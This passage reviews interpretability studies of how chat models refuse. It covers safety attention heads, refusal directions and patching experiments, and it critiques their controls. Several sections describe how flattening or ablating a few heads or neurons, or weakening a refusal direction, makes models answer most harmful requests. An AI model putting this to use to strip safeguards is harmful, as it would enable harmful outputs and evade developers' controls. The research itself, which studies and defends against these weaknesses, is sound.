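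Heads may also work together, so the researchers added Sahara, a greedy search for groups of heads. It starts with the highest-scoring head, repeatedly adds whichever head raises the group's score most, and never removes a head it has added. It usually stops at five or fewer. Building a group of five takes about 5,000 tests, whereas testing every possible group of five would take about nine trillion. However, a greedy search may never pick either of two heads that can stand in for each other.

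### One head in Llama-2

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, two 2023 chat models built on the same base model, on harmful requests from three benchmarks. In the first experiment, they flattened the highest-scoring head for each request, which holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters. Llama-2 then answered 64% of the harmful requests, up from 4%, and Vicuna answered 55%, up from 27%.

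They also compared flattening with scaling, for groups of one to five heads. The table gives the average rise in harmful answers across the five group sizes, in percentage points, on the benchmarks MaliciousInstruct (MI) and JailbreakBench (JBB):

| Model | Heads chosen for | Flattened, MI | Flattened, JBB | Scaled, MI | Scaled, JBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Whole dataset | 68 | 63 | 2 | 0 |
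| Llama-2 | Each request | 46 | 50 | 22 | 30 |
| Vicuna | Whole dataset | 11 | 33 | 13 | 8 |
| Vicuna | Each request | 20 | 33 | 15 | 10 |

Flattening had a far larger effect than scaling in Llama-2. In Vicuna the difference was smaller, and scaling had a slightly larger effect in one of the four comparisons. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract crucial information from the request, which a head can't do if it weights all tokens equally.

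Another possible explanation is spoofing, meaning that flattening a head feeds misleading input to later layers. Scaling a head's output almost to zero also deletes its information, so if refusal depended on that information, scaling should have reduced refusal too. Scaling had almost no effect in Llama-2, which suggests that the model can refuse without the scaled heads and that flattening works partly by spoofing. The table isn't enough to settle this, because the two methods' top ten heads overlap little. Flattening and scaling the same head would be a better comparison. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the scaling test misses some safety heads because of redundancy, which fits other cases where removing heads changed nothing.

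### Checks on the result

When Zhou and colleagues flattened one head chosen for the whole dataset, harmful answers in Llama-2 rose by 63 points on MaliciousInstruct and 58 on JailbreakBench. These increases were only three or four points smaller than when they chose a head separately for each request, so having 1,024 heads to choose from each time explains little of the result. They also flattened each of the 1,024 heads in turn. Most had a negligible effect, and the few that mattered were the same on both benchmarks. This sweep is the best control in the study because it compares the chosen head with every alternative and doesn't depend on Ships.

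A damaged model might also stop refusing because it can no longer understand the request. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested Llama-2 on five sets of questions about reading comprehension, science and common sense. Disabling safety heads lowered the scores a little. With flattening, the scores generally stayed above those of models compressed by two standard pruning methods, which remove less important weights. Replacing the safety head with the average of all the heads led to a similar conclusion. (Mean ablation usually refers to averaging one head over many prompts instead.) These results make a general breakdown unlikely, though answering short questions is easier than writing a coherent reply.

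The count of harmful answers is less reliable. A program searched each reply for about 40 refusal phrases and counted the reply as harmful if it found none. It also discarded very short or repetitive replies, which removed some obvious nonsense, but a long, rambling reply with none of the phrases would still count as harmful. The list contains ordinary words such as "However" and "responsible", so the program will have counted some harmful replies as refusals. The first kind of error raises the count and the second lowers it, and their net effect is unknown.

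Flattening more heads can weaken the effect. With heads chosen for each request, flattening one head in Llama-2 raised harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct by 66 points, but flattening two raised them by only 28. With heads chosen for a whole dataset, the effect peaked at three heads. Zhou and colleagues attribute the later decline to nonsensical output, which their filters count as harmless. Because Ships gives a high score for any change, some of the added heads could also have been ones that suppress refusal.

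The size of the effect also depends on the prompt format. The main experiments used a plain query-and-answer layout instead of Llama-2's chat template, to keep the results comparable across models. With the official template and a short system prompt, the intact model refused everything, and disabling the safety head raised the rate of harmful answers to just above 30%. That is still a large effect for one head, but only about half the rate in the main experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal in Llama-2 depends heavily on the template's closing tokens, so the plain layout may have left out part of the normal refusal mechanism.

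*SafeSeek* tests a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It learns an on–off switch for every component through optimisation instead of using Ships and the greedy search. When limited to heads, it switched off 8.89% of them, or about 91. Harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 60.2%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about ten points. Switching off 0.32% of the neurons and no heads raised harmful answers to 96.1% and lowered the MMLU score by about half as much. Refusal in this model therefore depends less on a handful of heads than the Llama-2 result would suggest. However, *SafeSeek* switches heads off by multiplying their outputs by zero, which resembles the scaling that had little effect in Llama-2, so a few heads in Llama-3.1 might still have a large effect if switched off by flattening.

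### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, score heads without removing them first. They measure how far a head's output at the last token, $O_h$, extends along Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction $r$:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

For each of 50 harmful requests, they ranked the heads in Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen2 models by this score and removed the highest-ranked ones. The moderation model Llama Guard 3 then classified the answers as harmful or not, which is a better test than checking them against a list of phrases. Harmful answers increased substantially in all four models, but only after a moderate number of heads were removed (between 20 and 50 in the published examples).

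This score is more specific than Ships because it measures only a head's effect along the refusal direction. One flaw is that it takes the absolute value, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes just as strongly towards it.

Removing heads can also damage a model in ways that look like safety. As Huang and colleagues removed more heads from the Qwen model, it more often apologized and replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. These replies made up 0% of the total with 50 heads removed, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A phrase list would have counted them as refusals, and a good judge would correctly label them harmless, even though the model had only become confused. With around 200 heads removed, the models' answers became incoherent or very short.

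### Training that spreads refusal over more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, the cause may be how developers train models rather than the architecture. Huang and colleagues tested this with attention head dropout. They trained each model further on 256 harmful instructions paired with the model's own responses, switching off a random half of the heads in every layer at each step so that the model could not rely on any particular head. They mixed in ordinary instructions without dropout to preserve the model's other abilities.

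After this training, harmful answers rose much more slowly as the researchers removed the top-ranked heads. Across four automated attack methods, the original models gave harmful answers in 38–100% of cases. The retrained versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen did so in at most 2% of cases, and the retrained Qwen2 in 1–21%. General ability, as measured by MMLU, fell by about one point in three models and was almost unchanged in the fourth. On a difficult set of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose by two points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the others.

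These results show that a model can be made less dependent on its top-ranked heads, but the reported comparison is with the original models, so some of the improvement could come from the extra safety training rather than from dropout. Comparing two models trained on the same data, one with dropout and one without, would separate the two effects. The slower rise in harmful answers could mean that refusal now depends on more heads, or that the ranking has become worse at finding the heads it depends on. Huang and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction after training, which makes the second explanation less likely.

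Two methods from August 2026 switch off neurons instead of heads during training. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) identifies the neurons that dominate refusal and keeps them off throughout further safety training. It also applies dropout to the remaining neurons so that refusal doesn't move to another small set. *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeats the search during training. Each time, it trains a linear probe for harm and suppresses the neurons with the largest weights. A probe can't show which neurons the model uses to refuse, so *NeuronGuard* may suppress some that have nothing to do with refusal.

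### Safety heads in vision-language models

Developers usually build vision-language models by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model, and the combined model tends to refuse fewer harmful requests than the original. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for the reason in individual attention heads. They trained a linear probe on each head's output, and the probes for more than half of the heads separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 80% accuracy. To narrow the list, they cut the training data to 0.1% of the dataset and kept the heads whose probes still worked.

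Removing 32 of these heads lowered the refusal rate by 15% and left scores on a general test of image understanding almost unchanged. Removing 32 random heads also shifted the refusal rate, but the model began to give irrelevant replies. A change in refusals therefore isn't enough to identify a safety head. The selected heads differed from random ones because removing 32 of them preserved general ability, though removing 64 severely damaged it too.

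Zheng and colleagues also counted how many heads qualified in different versions of the model LLaVA. With images, fewer heads qualified and the refusal rate was lower than with text alone. Further safety training raised the refusal rate from 42% to 81% and increased the number of qualifying heads. This fits their suggestion that adding vision weakens refusal by leaving fewer safety heads. But the count measures only how many heads carry readable information about harm, and training could have changed something else that affected both the count and the refusal rate.

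Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, applied flattening and the angle version of Ships to three vision-language models. They ranked heads on 100 harmful prompts that the model refused. As a control, which the original study of Llama-2 lacked, they ranked the heads again on 100 harmless questions about images and dropped any head near the top of both lists. This partly answers the objection that Ships gives high scores for any change, because a head that matters for every prompt should rank high on both lists.

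The remaining heads were mostly in early layers. Disabling the top five made the models answer an average of 47% of the harmful prompts they had previously refused. The rate was 59% for LLaVA-1.5 and 67% for MiniGPT-v2, which implies only about 15% for the third model, Qwen-VL. These refusals may have been unusually fragile. The intact models answered 91–99% of the harmful prompts in the source benchmark, so the few they refused could have been borderline cases.

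The early location agrees with the original Ships study, whose most important Llama-2 head was also in an early layer. But Huang and colleagues found the critical heads mainly in the middle and upper layers, including in Llama-2. The scoring methods probably explain much of the conflict. Disabling an early head changes the input to every later layer, so a score based on the final activations or next-word probabilities can favour early heads. The projection score counts only what a head adds directly along the refusal direction, and it can favour later heads, partly because activations grow with depth. An early head that picks out a dangerous phrase could top the first ranking and be missing from the second. The reverse could happen for a middle-layer head that carries the harm signal to the decision position, even though both heads would belong to the same pathway. Huang and colleagues didn't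 test this directly, because they removed only heads that ranked highly on the projection score.

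## Tests of the link from harm signal to refusal

The middle layers could carry a harm signal, and the late layers a refusal verdict, without the first causing the second. To test for a causal link, researchers change components that seem to carry the harm signal and measure what happens later in the network. Three 2026 studies did this, and all found an effect in the expected direction. The clearest evidence comes from Weng and colleagues, who made two models refuse many more harmless requests by copying in attention outputs from harmful prompts. Resetting later MLPs undid most of the change. The effect was much weaker in some other models, and it didn't depend on one particular set of late layers.

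### Patching in both directions

Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on a matched prompt, such as from a request to make a bomb into a request to make a model. Researchers often report the effect as a share of the difference between the two unpatched runs.

Suppose that a late head's push towards refusal is 10 on the harmful prompt and 2 on the harmless one, a gap of 8. Copying the harmless output of some earlier heads into the harmful run lowers the push from 10 to 8, or 25% of the gap. Copying their harmful output into the harmless run raises it from 2 to 6, or 50% of the gap. If the late head only added up its inputs, the two percentages would be equal. A larger effect in the harmless run suggests something like the OR gate that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, with other sources of the signal still active in the harmful run.

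Ablation can't show whether a head carries information about harm, because it only removes the head's normal output. It can also weaken refusal through spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later layers, even if the head carries no such information. Patching inserts the output the head produces on another prompt that differs in little besides harm, so a change in refusal has to come from that difference. Patching can also switch refusal on in a harmless run, which general damage to the model is unlikely to do.

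This precision limits what patching can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden will find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that handle political leaders in general. Similarly, patching between a prompt about a bomb and one about a model will miss a component that pushes equally towards refusal on every prompt.

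Patching can also put the network into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that activations after an intervention often differ from any the network normally produces. Even a head's output from a real run forms a new combination when patched into a different run. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which patching part of an activation produced the expected behaviour through a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how often this happens.

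Finally, a successful patch does not show whether a middle-layer head affects the output directly or through, for example, an MLP ten layers later. To distinguish these routes, the experimenter has to block one and measure how much of the effect remains.

### Detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads

*From Detection to Refusal* divides the safety subnetwork into three groups. Detection heads identify the harmful part of a request, safety neurons strengthen the signal, and refusal heads turn it into a refusal. The study tested six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 51 pairs of prompts that were nearly identical apart from the harmful word.

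The score for detection heads measures where a head looks. If $A_h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the last prompt token to the word that differs, the score is

$$D_h = \overline{A_h^{\text{harmful}} - A_h^{\text{neutral}}}$$

where the bar is an average over the pairs. A head that gives "bomb" a weight of 0.30 and "model" a weight of 0.05 gets 0.25 for that pair. The heads with the highest scores were mainly in the early and middle layers. The score says nothing about what a head writes into the residual stream, so a head attracted to any unusual or vivid word could also qualify.

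The other two groups share a score based on what a component writes. At each layer, the study computed a refusal direction $d$, the average residual stream while the model wrote its responses to harmful prompts minus the average while it wrote its responses to neutral ones. For a component whose average output during a response is $o$, the score is

$$c = \overline{o \cdot d}$$

averaged over the responses to harmful prompts. Attention heads with high scores are the refusal heads, and MLP neurons with high scores are the safety neurons. Because the direction comes from finished responses, it captures the wording of refusals as well as the decision to refuse. A head that only helps to phrase an apology could score highly.

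In the main tests, the study measured how far the refusal heads' output extended along the refusal direction. Removing up to 5% of all attention heads, starting with the highest-scoring detection heads and leaving the refusal heads in place, steeply reduced this contribution. Removing up to 3% of the neurons, starting with the top safety neurons, reduced it even more. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen heads or neurons had little effect on average over ten draws.

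This comparison makes it unlikely that removing just any set of that size would have the same effect. The evidence is weaker for the neurons, because the safety score favours neurons with large outputs. A random set of the same number of neurons probably adds much less to the residual stream, so removing it disturbs the model less. A fairer control would use random neurons with outputs as large as those of the safety neurons.

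The study then patched the detection heads' output between the two prompts of each pair. The table shows how much of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution each patch accounted for.

| Model | Harmless output into harmful run | Harmful output into harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
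| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

Zeroing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads. A shared cause driving both groups could not have explained this, because zeroing the detection heads leaves everything before them unchanged. *From Detection to Refusal* nevertheless argues that patching was necessary because ablation can't exclude such a cause. Patching does add evidence that the refusal heads respond to the content of the detection heads' output, not merely to its absence.

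In all six models, inserting the detection heads' harmful output did more to start the refusal signal than removing that output did to stop it. This suggests that other components also carry information about harm. Arditi and Balcells Obeso's six heads in Llama-2 behaved similarly.

In Llama-3, unlike in the other models, replacing the detection heads' output on harmful prompts had almost no effect on the refusal heads. The gap between harmful and neutral prompts was also much smaller than in the other models. The study suggests that Llama-3's pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads. The selection score may also have missed the heads that matter, since it measures only attention from the last token.

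Another test checked whether the detection heads respond to harm or to anything unusual. In three of the models, the heads' contribution to the refusal direction was about three to four times as large for harmful prompts as for harmless prompts that sound harmful. It was smaller still for difficult maths problems. The refusal heads were less selective. In Llama-2, their average contribution was 0.235 for harmful prompts and 0.148 for ordinary neutral ones, so a large part of it did not depend on the request.

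These tests measured the output of heads that the study called refusal heads because their output points along a refusal direction. None of the tests measured whether the model refused. A large change in these heads' output could leave the model's answer the same, especially if the late MLPs contribute most of the signal along that direction.

### Strengthening the circuit

The study's main behavioural test strengthened the three groups by doubling the output of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads and multiplying the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. The study then gave the models harmful requests with GCG strings attached, which are automatically generated to prevent a refusal. Llama Guard judged whether each response was safe.

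Averaged over the six models, 42% of responses were safe before any change. Strengthening the detection heads alone raised this to 66%, the refusal heads alone to 64%, and the neurons alone to 72%. Strengthening all three raised it to 86%. The effects partly add up, as one would expect if the three groups contribute to the same outcome. In Llama-3, however, adding the neurons to the strengthened heads lowered the share of safe responses to plain harmful requests from 100% to 91%.

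The attack strings in that comparison were generated against the original models. In a harder test, the study made the best combination for each model permanent and generated new strings against the edited model. The average safety rate rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. (One of the study's tables gives a higher figure for Qwen3, which would make the average 70.7%.) Much of the protection remained, but some of the earlier gain probably came from the old strings working less well on models they weren't made for. The gains were uneven. Qwen2.5's safety rate rose from 30% to 70%, while Guanaco's rose only from 10% to 18%.

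The edits lowered accuracy on four standard benchmarks by an average of 1.7 points according to the abstract, or 2.0 points when calculated from the full results. Qwen2.5 lost nearly eight points on questions about everyday physical reasoning. Llama-2's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 18.4. Over-refusal on 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful increased in five of the six models, and the average rose from 34% to 41%. Mistral had the largest increase, from 32% to 48%. *From Detection to Refusal* describes the changes as marginal and argues that strengthening sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. That fits Llama-2, where over-refusal fell by five points, but in the other models some of the extra safety seems to come from a greater tendency to refuse.

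In a blind review of 100 pooled responses, a human annotator also rated the edited models as safer, judging 94% of their responses safe, compared with 68% for the original models. But the protocol counted incoherent responses as safe, so some of the responses judged safe may not have been proper refusals.

The strengthening test shows that these components can affect behaviour, but not that models normally refuse through them. Adding a refusal direction to the residual stream also makes models refuse, regardless of where the signal usually comes from. Across three models, the study found an average safety rate of 98% when it strengthened the circuit and 83% when it steered along the refusal direction. It did not report the effect of strengthening random heads or neurons.

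The reverse test is harder to interpret. When the study removed 5% of the circuit, starting with the highest-scoring components, the safety rate under attack fell in all six models, from a range of 3% to 75% to a range of 0% to 16%. This experiment had no random control, which matters because strengthening the heads too much also lowered safety. At the most extreme setting, no model gave safe responses more than 16% of the time. The safety rate can therefore fall because the network was disturbed, even when the disturbance amplifies the heads that are supposed to produce refusals.

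### A gate and its amplifiers

Frank looked for individual attention heads that connect a detected topic to the model's response. The most detailed case is Qwen3-8B, where the signal for political sensitivity forms at layers 15 and 16. According to Frank, a gate head reads this signal soon afterwards, and amplifier heads in later layers boost it.

Frank paired politically sensitive questions with control questions of the same form. In one pair, the sensitive question was what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the control was what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989. Frank measured the routing signal, the difference between the two prompts in how strongly the model favoured refusal words over the first word of its ordinary answer.

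Frank patched one head at a time in both directions and measured how much the routing signal fell in the sensitive run (necessity) and rose in the control run (sufficiency). A head that passes both tests counts as a gate because it can start the process, while one that passes only the necessity test counts as an amplifier because it needs a signal from somewhere else.

One head in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B ranked very differently depending on the method. It was below 150th out of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output words, sixth when Frank ablated the political direction in one head at a time, and first in the patching tests. Its attention fits the role of a gate, since it focuses on the sensitive word in a sensitive question and on punctuation in a control question. The amplifier heads, in layers 22 and 23, attend mainly to formatting and position.

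Patching the gate head reduced the routing signal by only 1.1% in the necessity test and raised it by only 0.3% in the sufficiency test. Frank calls the gate causally necessary because these effects were very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). But nearly 99% of the signal remained in the necessity test, so the result doesn't show that refusal depends on the gate. The effect was larger in the necessity test than in the sufficiency test, the reverse of the pattern for detection heads in *From Detection to Refusal*. A single gate may depend on other heads that the control prompt does not activate.

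In the knockout cascade, Frank zeroed the gate and measured the amplifiers' contributions over 120 pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-8B, five of six amplifiers weakened by 5–26%, and the sixth, which opposes the others, strengthened. Three of five amplifiers weakened in each of the other two models, by 6–16% in Phi-4-mini and 2–10% in Gemma-2-2B.

As a control, Frank zeroed ten random heads at similar depths. Zeroing them weakened the amplifiers by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most, compared with 10.5% for the gate. This supports a special role for the gate, but the control is small. If the gate were no different from the ten random heads, it would still have the largest effect about one time in eleven.

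The political prompts also limit how far the Qwen3-8B result applies to refusal. The model refused almost nothing except the questions about Tiananmen Square, so it answered most of the prompts behind the routing signal, some of them in line with the Chinese government's position. Frank collected 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests for tests on other models, but the head-by-head analysis of Qwen3-8B is about political censorship.

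This may explain why Frank's results conflict with those of Weng and colleagues. Frank attributes about 77% of the routing signal in Qwen3-8B to attention heads and 23% to MLPs. In the same model, Weng and colleagues found an MLP total of 16.7 and an attention total of −1.9 with their main list of refusal words. They used harmful requests, which the model mostly refuses. Frank's shares also depend heavily on the prompts, and the MLP share rises to about 61% when all the prompts concern one topic.

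Frank has better behavioural evidence for the detected signal than for the gate. Weakening that signal in the residual stream gradually lowered the refusal rate on Tiananmen questions from 100% to zero. In Phi-4-mini, a similar change turned refusals of harmful requests into harmful answers. Refusal therefore depends on the signal in both cases, but these tests don't show that the signal reaches the output through the gate.

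### Gates in the last layer

Frank reports the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in 12 models from six developers. For nine of the models, the only evidence is patching tests on single heads. The table shows the depth of the top head in each model, calculated from the head's layer number (counting from zero) and the model's number of layers.

| Model | Layer of top head | Number of layers | Relative depth | Necessity |
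|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 80 | 33% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 32 | 42% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 36 | 49% | 1.1% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19 | 40 | 49% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 26 | 52% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56 | 64 | 89% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 28 | 93% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 | 42 | 93% | 1.9% |
| Phi-4 | 38 | 40 | 97% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27 | 28 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 31 | 32 | 100% | 1.0% |
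| Qwen2.5-72B | 79 | 80 | 100% | 1.3% |

In seven of the 12 models, the top head is at least 89% of the way through the network, and in three of these it is in the last layer. A head in the last layer can't trigger amplifier heads in later layers and can affect only the last MLP and the output. The top head in these three models may help to write the answer, but it can't be a gate in the sense Frank describes for Qwen3-8B.

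All three models with a knockout cascade have their top head near the middle, so the gate-and-amplifier account has full support only in models where the patching test happened to select a middle-layer head. The Llama-3.3-70B result is also less clear than it looks, because Frank's usual screening method suggested a head in layer 77 and a different method found the stronger candidate in layer 26.

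The top head is in the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model but a third of the way through the 70-billion-parameter one. This counts against Frank's suggestion that gates move deeper in larger models because those models need more layers to form the harm signal. The patching test may also favour late heads in some models because those heads' output reaches the score directly, with few later layers to weaken or correct the change.

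The top-ranked head also depends on the choice of prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was in layer 13 with 16 pairs of prompts and in layer 27 with 120 pairs. Frank cites this to argue for large sets of prompts. Patching does have one practical advantage, since it still finds measurable effects in large models where ablating a single head does almost nothing.

### Restoring the MLPs

In a preliminary experiment, Weng and colleagues also tested the route from harm signal to refusal by patching one attention or MLP update at a time, at the position just before the answer. Across 21 model configurations without written reasoning, inserting a harmful prompt's attention update into a harmless run generally raised the final refusal evidence, and the reverse patch lowered it. Attention patches had little effect on the MLP in the same layer, so if attention acts through MLPs, it must act mostly through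 those in later layers.

In the main experiment, they patched several middle attention layers together and then blocked part of the later route. They compared three runs of each prompt:

- The normal run gives a final refusal evidence of $S_{\text{clean}}$.
- In the patched run, the selected attention layers have the outputs they gave on the matched prompt, and the evidence is $S_P$.
- In the restored run, the attention patch stays in place, but selected later MLPs have the outputs they gave in the normal run. The evidence is $S_{P+D}$.

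The total effect of the patch, $T$, then splits into a blocked part, $B$, and a remaining part, $R$:

$$\underbrace{S_P - S_{\text{clean}}}_{T} = \underbrace{(S_P - S_{P+D})}_{B} + \underbrace{(S_{P+D} - S_{\text{clean}})}_{R}$$

The two $S_{P+D}$ terms cancel, so the equation holds whatever the model does, and only the sizes of the parts are informative. If the evidence is −4 in the normal run, 1 after the patch and −3 after restoration, then $T$ = 5, $B$ = 4 and $R$ = 1. In this sense, the selected MLPs account for 80% of the effect, and the rest reaches the output by other routes. The blocked share is negative if restoring a component makes the patch more effective.

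Gemma-4-12B gave the strongest result. The model normally refused 14 of 100 harmless requests. When Weng and colleagues patched in attention from the matching harmful requests in layers 25–28, it refused 58. When they also restored the MLPs in layers 32–35, it refused 16, so restoration removed 42 of the 44 refusals that the patch had added.

Restoration blocked 82% of the change in refusal evidence in that experiment, compared with 95% of the added refusals. The gap is unsurprising because the model stops refusing a request once the evidence falls far enough, even if some of the patch's effect remains. The table gives the behavioural results for all four models that the study tested without written reasoning. Each cell shows the number out of 100 in the normal, patched and restored runs.

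| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 → 58 → 16 | 4 → 22 → 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 → 39 → 14 | 7 → 16 → 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 → 24 → 14 | 8 → 10 → 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 → 29 → 31 | 2 → 2 → 3 |

This is stronger evidence than a change in the output of selected heads, because the models wrote complete responses and a separate model judged whether they had refused. It also tests the link between the stages more directly than the earlier experiments did, because the patch changes the harm signal from attention and restoration shows that much of its effect on refusal passes through later MLPs.

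As in *From Detection to Refusal*, adding the harmful signal had a larger effect than removing it. In Gemma-4-12B, the patch added 44 refusals of harmless requests but only 18 answers to harmful ones. This may be because Weng and colleagues changed only the position just before the answer, so later attention layers could still use the words of the harmful request at earlier positions.

The link varies widely between models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the patch changed almost no answers, perhaps partly because the selection rule chose only one attention layer, compared with four in Gemma-4-12B. The choice of a single layer can't explain the result for refusal evidence, because there was an effect on that evidence, but restoring the selected MLPs removed only 19% of it in one direction and 11% in the other. Either most of the effect in this model takes another route, or the study restored the wrong MLPs.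 The patch also changed very few answers in the three models that the study tested after written reasoning.

### Does it matter which layers the experiment restores?

Restoring any part of a network to its normal state might weaken a patch, so Weng and colleagues compared restoring the MLPs with restoring attention in the same later layers. They chose the layers using 50 pairs of prompts and tested them on another 50. Restoring the MLPs removed 27% of the patch's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma-4-12B. Restoring attention removed 19% in Gemma and made the patch more effective in the other two models. In all three models, more of the effect passed through the MLPs than through attention in those layers.

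The researchers also compared the selected MLPs with an equal number of MLPs drawn at random from the layers after the attention patch:

| Model | Direction of patch | Blocked by selected MLPs | Blocked by random later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful into harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful into harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless into harmful | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Harmful into harmless | 82% | 74% |
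| Gemma-4-12B | Harmless into harmful | 87% | 84% |

Llama has no result for the reverse direction because the patch itself had no clear effect on refusal evidence. The selected MLPs blocked more of the patch's effect than random later MLPs in every comparison, but the advantage was large only in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-4-12B, which had the strongest behavioural result, the random MLPs blocked nearly as much as the selected ones. One of Gemma's four random layers was also a selected layer, which may explain some of the similarity. Each model had only one random set, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

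These controls support a link from middle-layer attention to later MLPs, but they count against a narrow circuit with a few essential MLPs, because resetting any of several different sets of layers can interrupt the effect. The MLPs may work in sequence, each responding to the output of earlier ones, so that resetting any few of them weakens the rest. The study did not test this explanation.

Training may also affect which late components matter. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse in three different ways and then patched each version. Patching the whole residual stream had its largest effect in late layers in every version. This is weak evidence about where refusal arises, since replacing the stream near the end of the network replaces most of the finished output.

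The patches of single components are more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on example responses, the component with the largest effect was an attention head in layer 30 that opposed refusal. After training on examples with written reasons for each safety decision, the largest effect came from the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, and it promoted refusal. After training on preferred and rejected responses, the effect was spread over several MLPs. All three versions started from the same base model, so a circuit found in one chat model may differ in a version with different safety training.

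## Why removing a few heads often changes little

Flattening one attention head made Llama-2-7b-chat answer most harmful requests, but the same model kept refusing when Arditi and Balcells Obeso ablated six heads. Newer studies also disagree. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) cut the rate of harmful answers from reasoning models to below 10% by ablating about 3% of the heads, chosen because they suppress refusal. Frank found that removing any single head from Phi-4-mini had no effect on the model's behaviour. The most likely explanation is that refusal depends on many components at once, so enough remain when one is removed. Later components may also compensate for part of the loss, but the evidence for this in refusal is weaker.

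### Ablation in small and large models

Frank measured how much a head matters by removing the part of its output along the political-sensitivity direction and recording how much the routing signal fell. The routing signal is the model's extra preference for refusal words on a sensitive question. The table shows the largest effect of any single head in four pairs of related models.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Times weaker |
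|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B, 32B) | 0.137 | 0.105 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2 (2B, 9B) | 1.015 | 0.129 | 8 |
| Phi-4 (3.8B, 14B) | 1.422 | 0.083 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B, 72B) | 0.906 | 0.016 | 58 |

Larger models have more heads, but that explains only part of the decline. Qwen2.5-72B has 5,120 heads and Qwen2.5-7B has 784, so spreading the same signal evenly over all of them would weaken each head's effect by a factor of about 6.5, not 58. The effects also appear to be in the raw units of the word score rather than shares of each model's total signal, so some of the decline could come from a weaker signal overall.

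Model size does not reliably predict the effect of removing heads. The effect barely changed between the two Qwen3 models, and in Mistral-7B it was only 0.015, about the same as in the model ten times larger. In Llama-3.3-70B it was 0.382, ten times the effect in Llama-3.2-3B, although these models come from different generations. Patching effects changed much less with size.

The routing signal is a score, so a small change in it need not change what the model does. When Frank tested Phi-4-mini, which has 768 heads, removing one head did not change its behaviour, but removing a band of 26 ended 40% of refusals. The test used only 30 prompts, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 25% and 58%. It also relied on a simple automatic classifier and did not compare the result with removing 26 random heads.

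In Phi-4-mini, Frank found one group of heads that favours refusal, whose contributions rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and another that opposes it. The leading heads of the two groups had a correlation of −0.86. On this account, the outcome depends on the balance between the groups, and a single head rarely changes it. Patching the ten strongest heads in favour of refusal had only 3.3 times the effect of patching the gate head alone.

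A 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' ablation in Llama-3.1-8B tested for redundancy between layers instead of heads. Removing every layer's own refusal direction stopped the model from refusing 97 of 100 harmful requests. The number was 98 when the replication spared the layer whose direction had the strongest effect. It concluded that refusal is spread redundantly across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

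The residual stream makes it hard to conclude from this experiment that the model could refuse without the spared layer's work. Whatever that layer held along its refusal direction passed to the next layer, where the next removal probably deleted most of it. The experiment therefore shows only that an experimenter doesn't have to intervene at the spared layer.

### Copies, counterweights and dormant features

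Suppose that a model refuses whenever the total push towards refusal is above 5. On some harmful prompt the total is 10, of which head A supplies 4. The model could still refuse without head A for any of these reasons:

| Explanation | Other components before | Other components after | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | Add 6 | Still add 6 | 6 |
| A counterweight | Most add 9, one subtracts 3 | Most add 9, one subtracts 1 | 8 |
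| A dormant feature | Most add 6, one adds 0 | Most add 6, one adds 3 | 9 |

Counterweights and dormant features are forms of self-repair, in which other components change their output after the ablation. Parallel copies don't require such a change.

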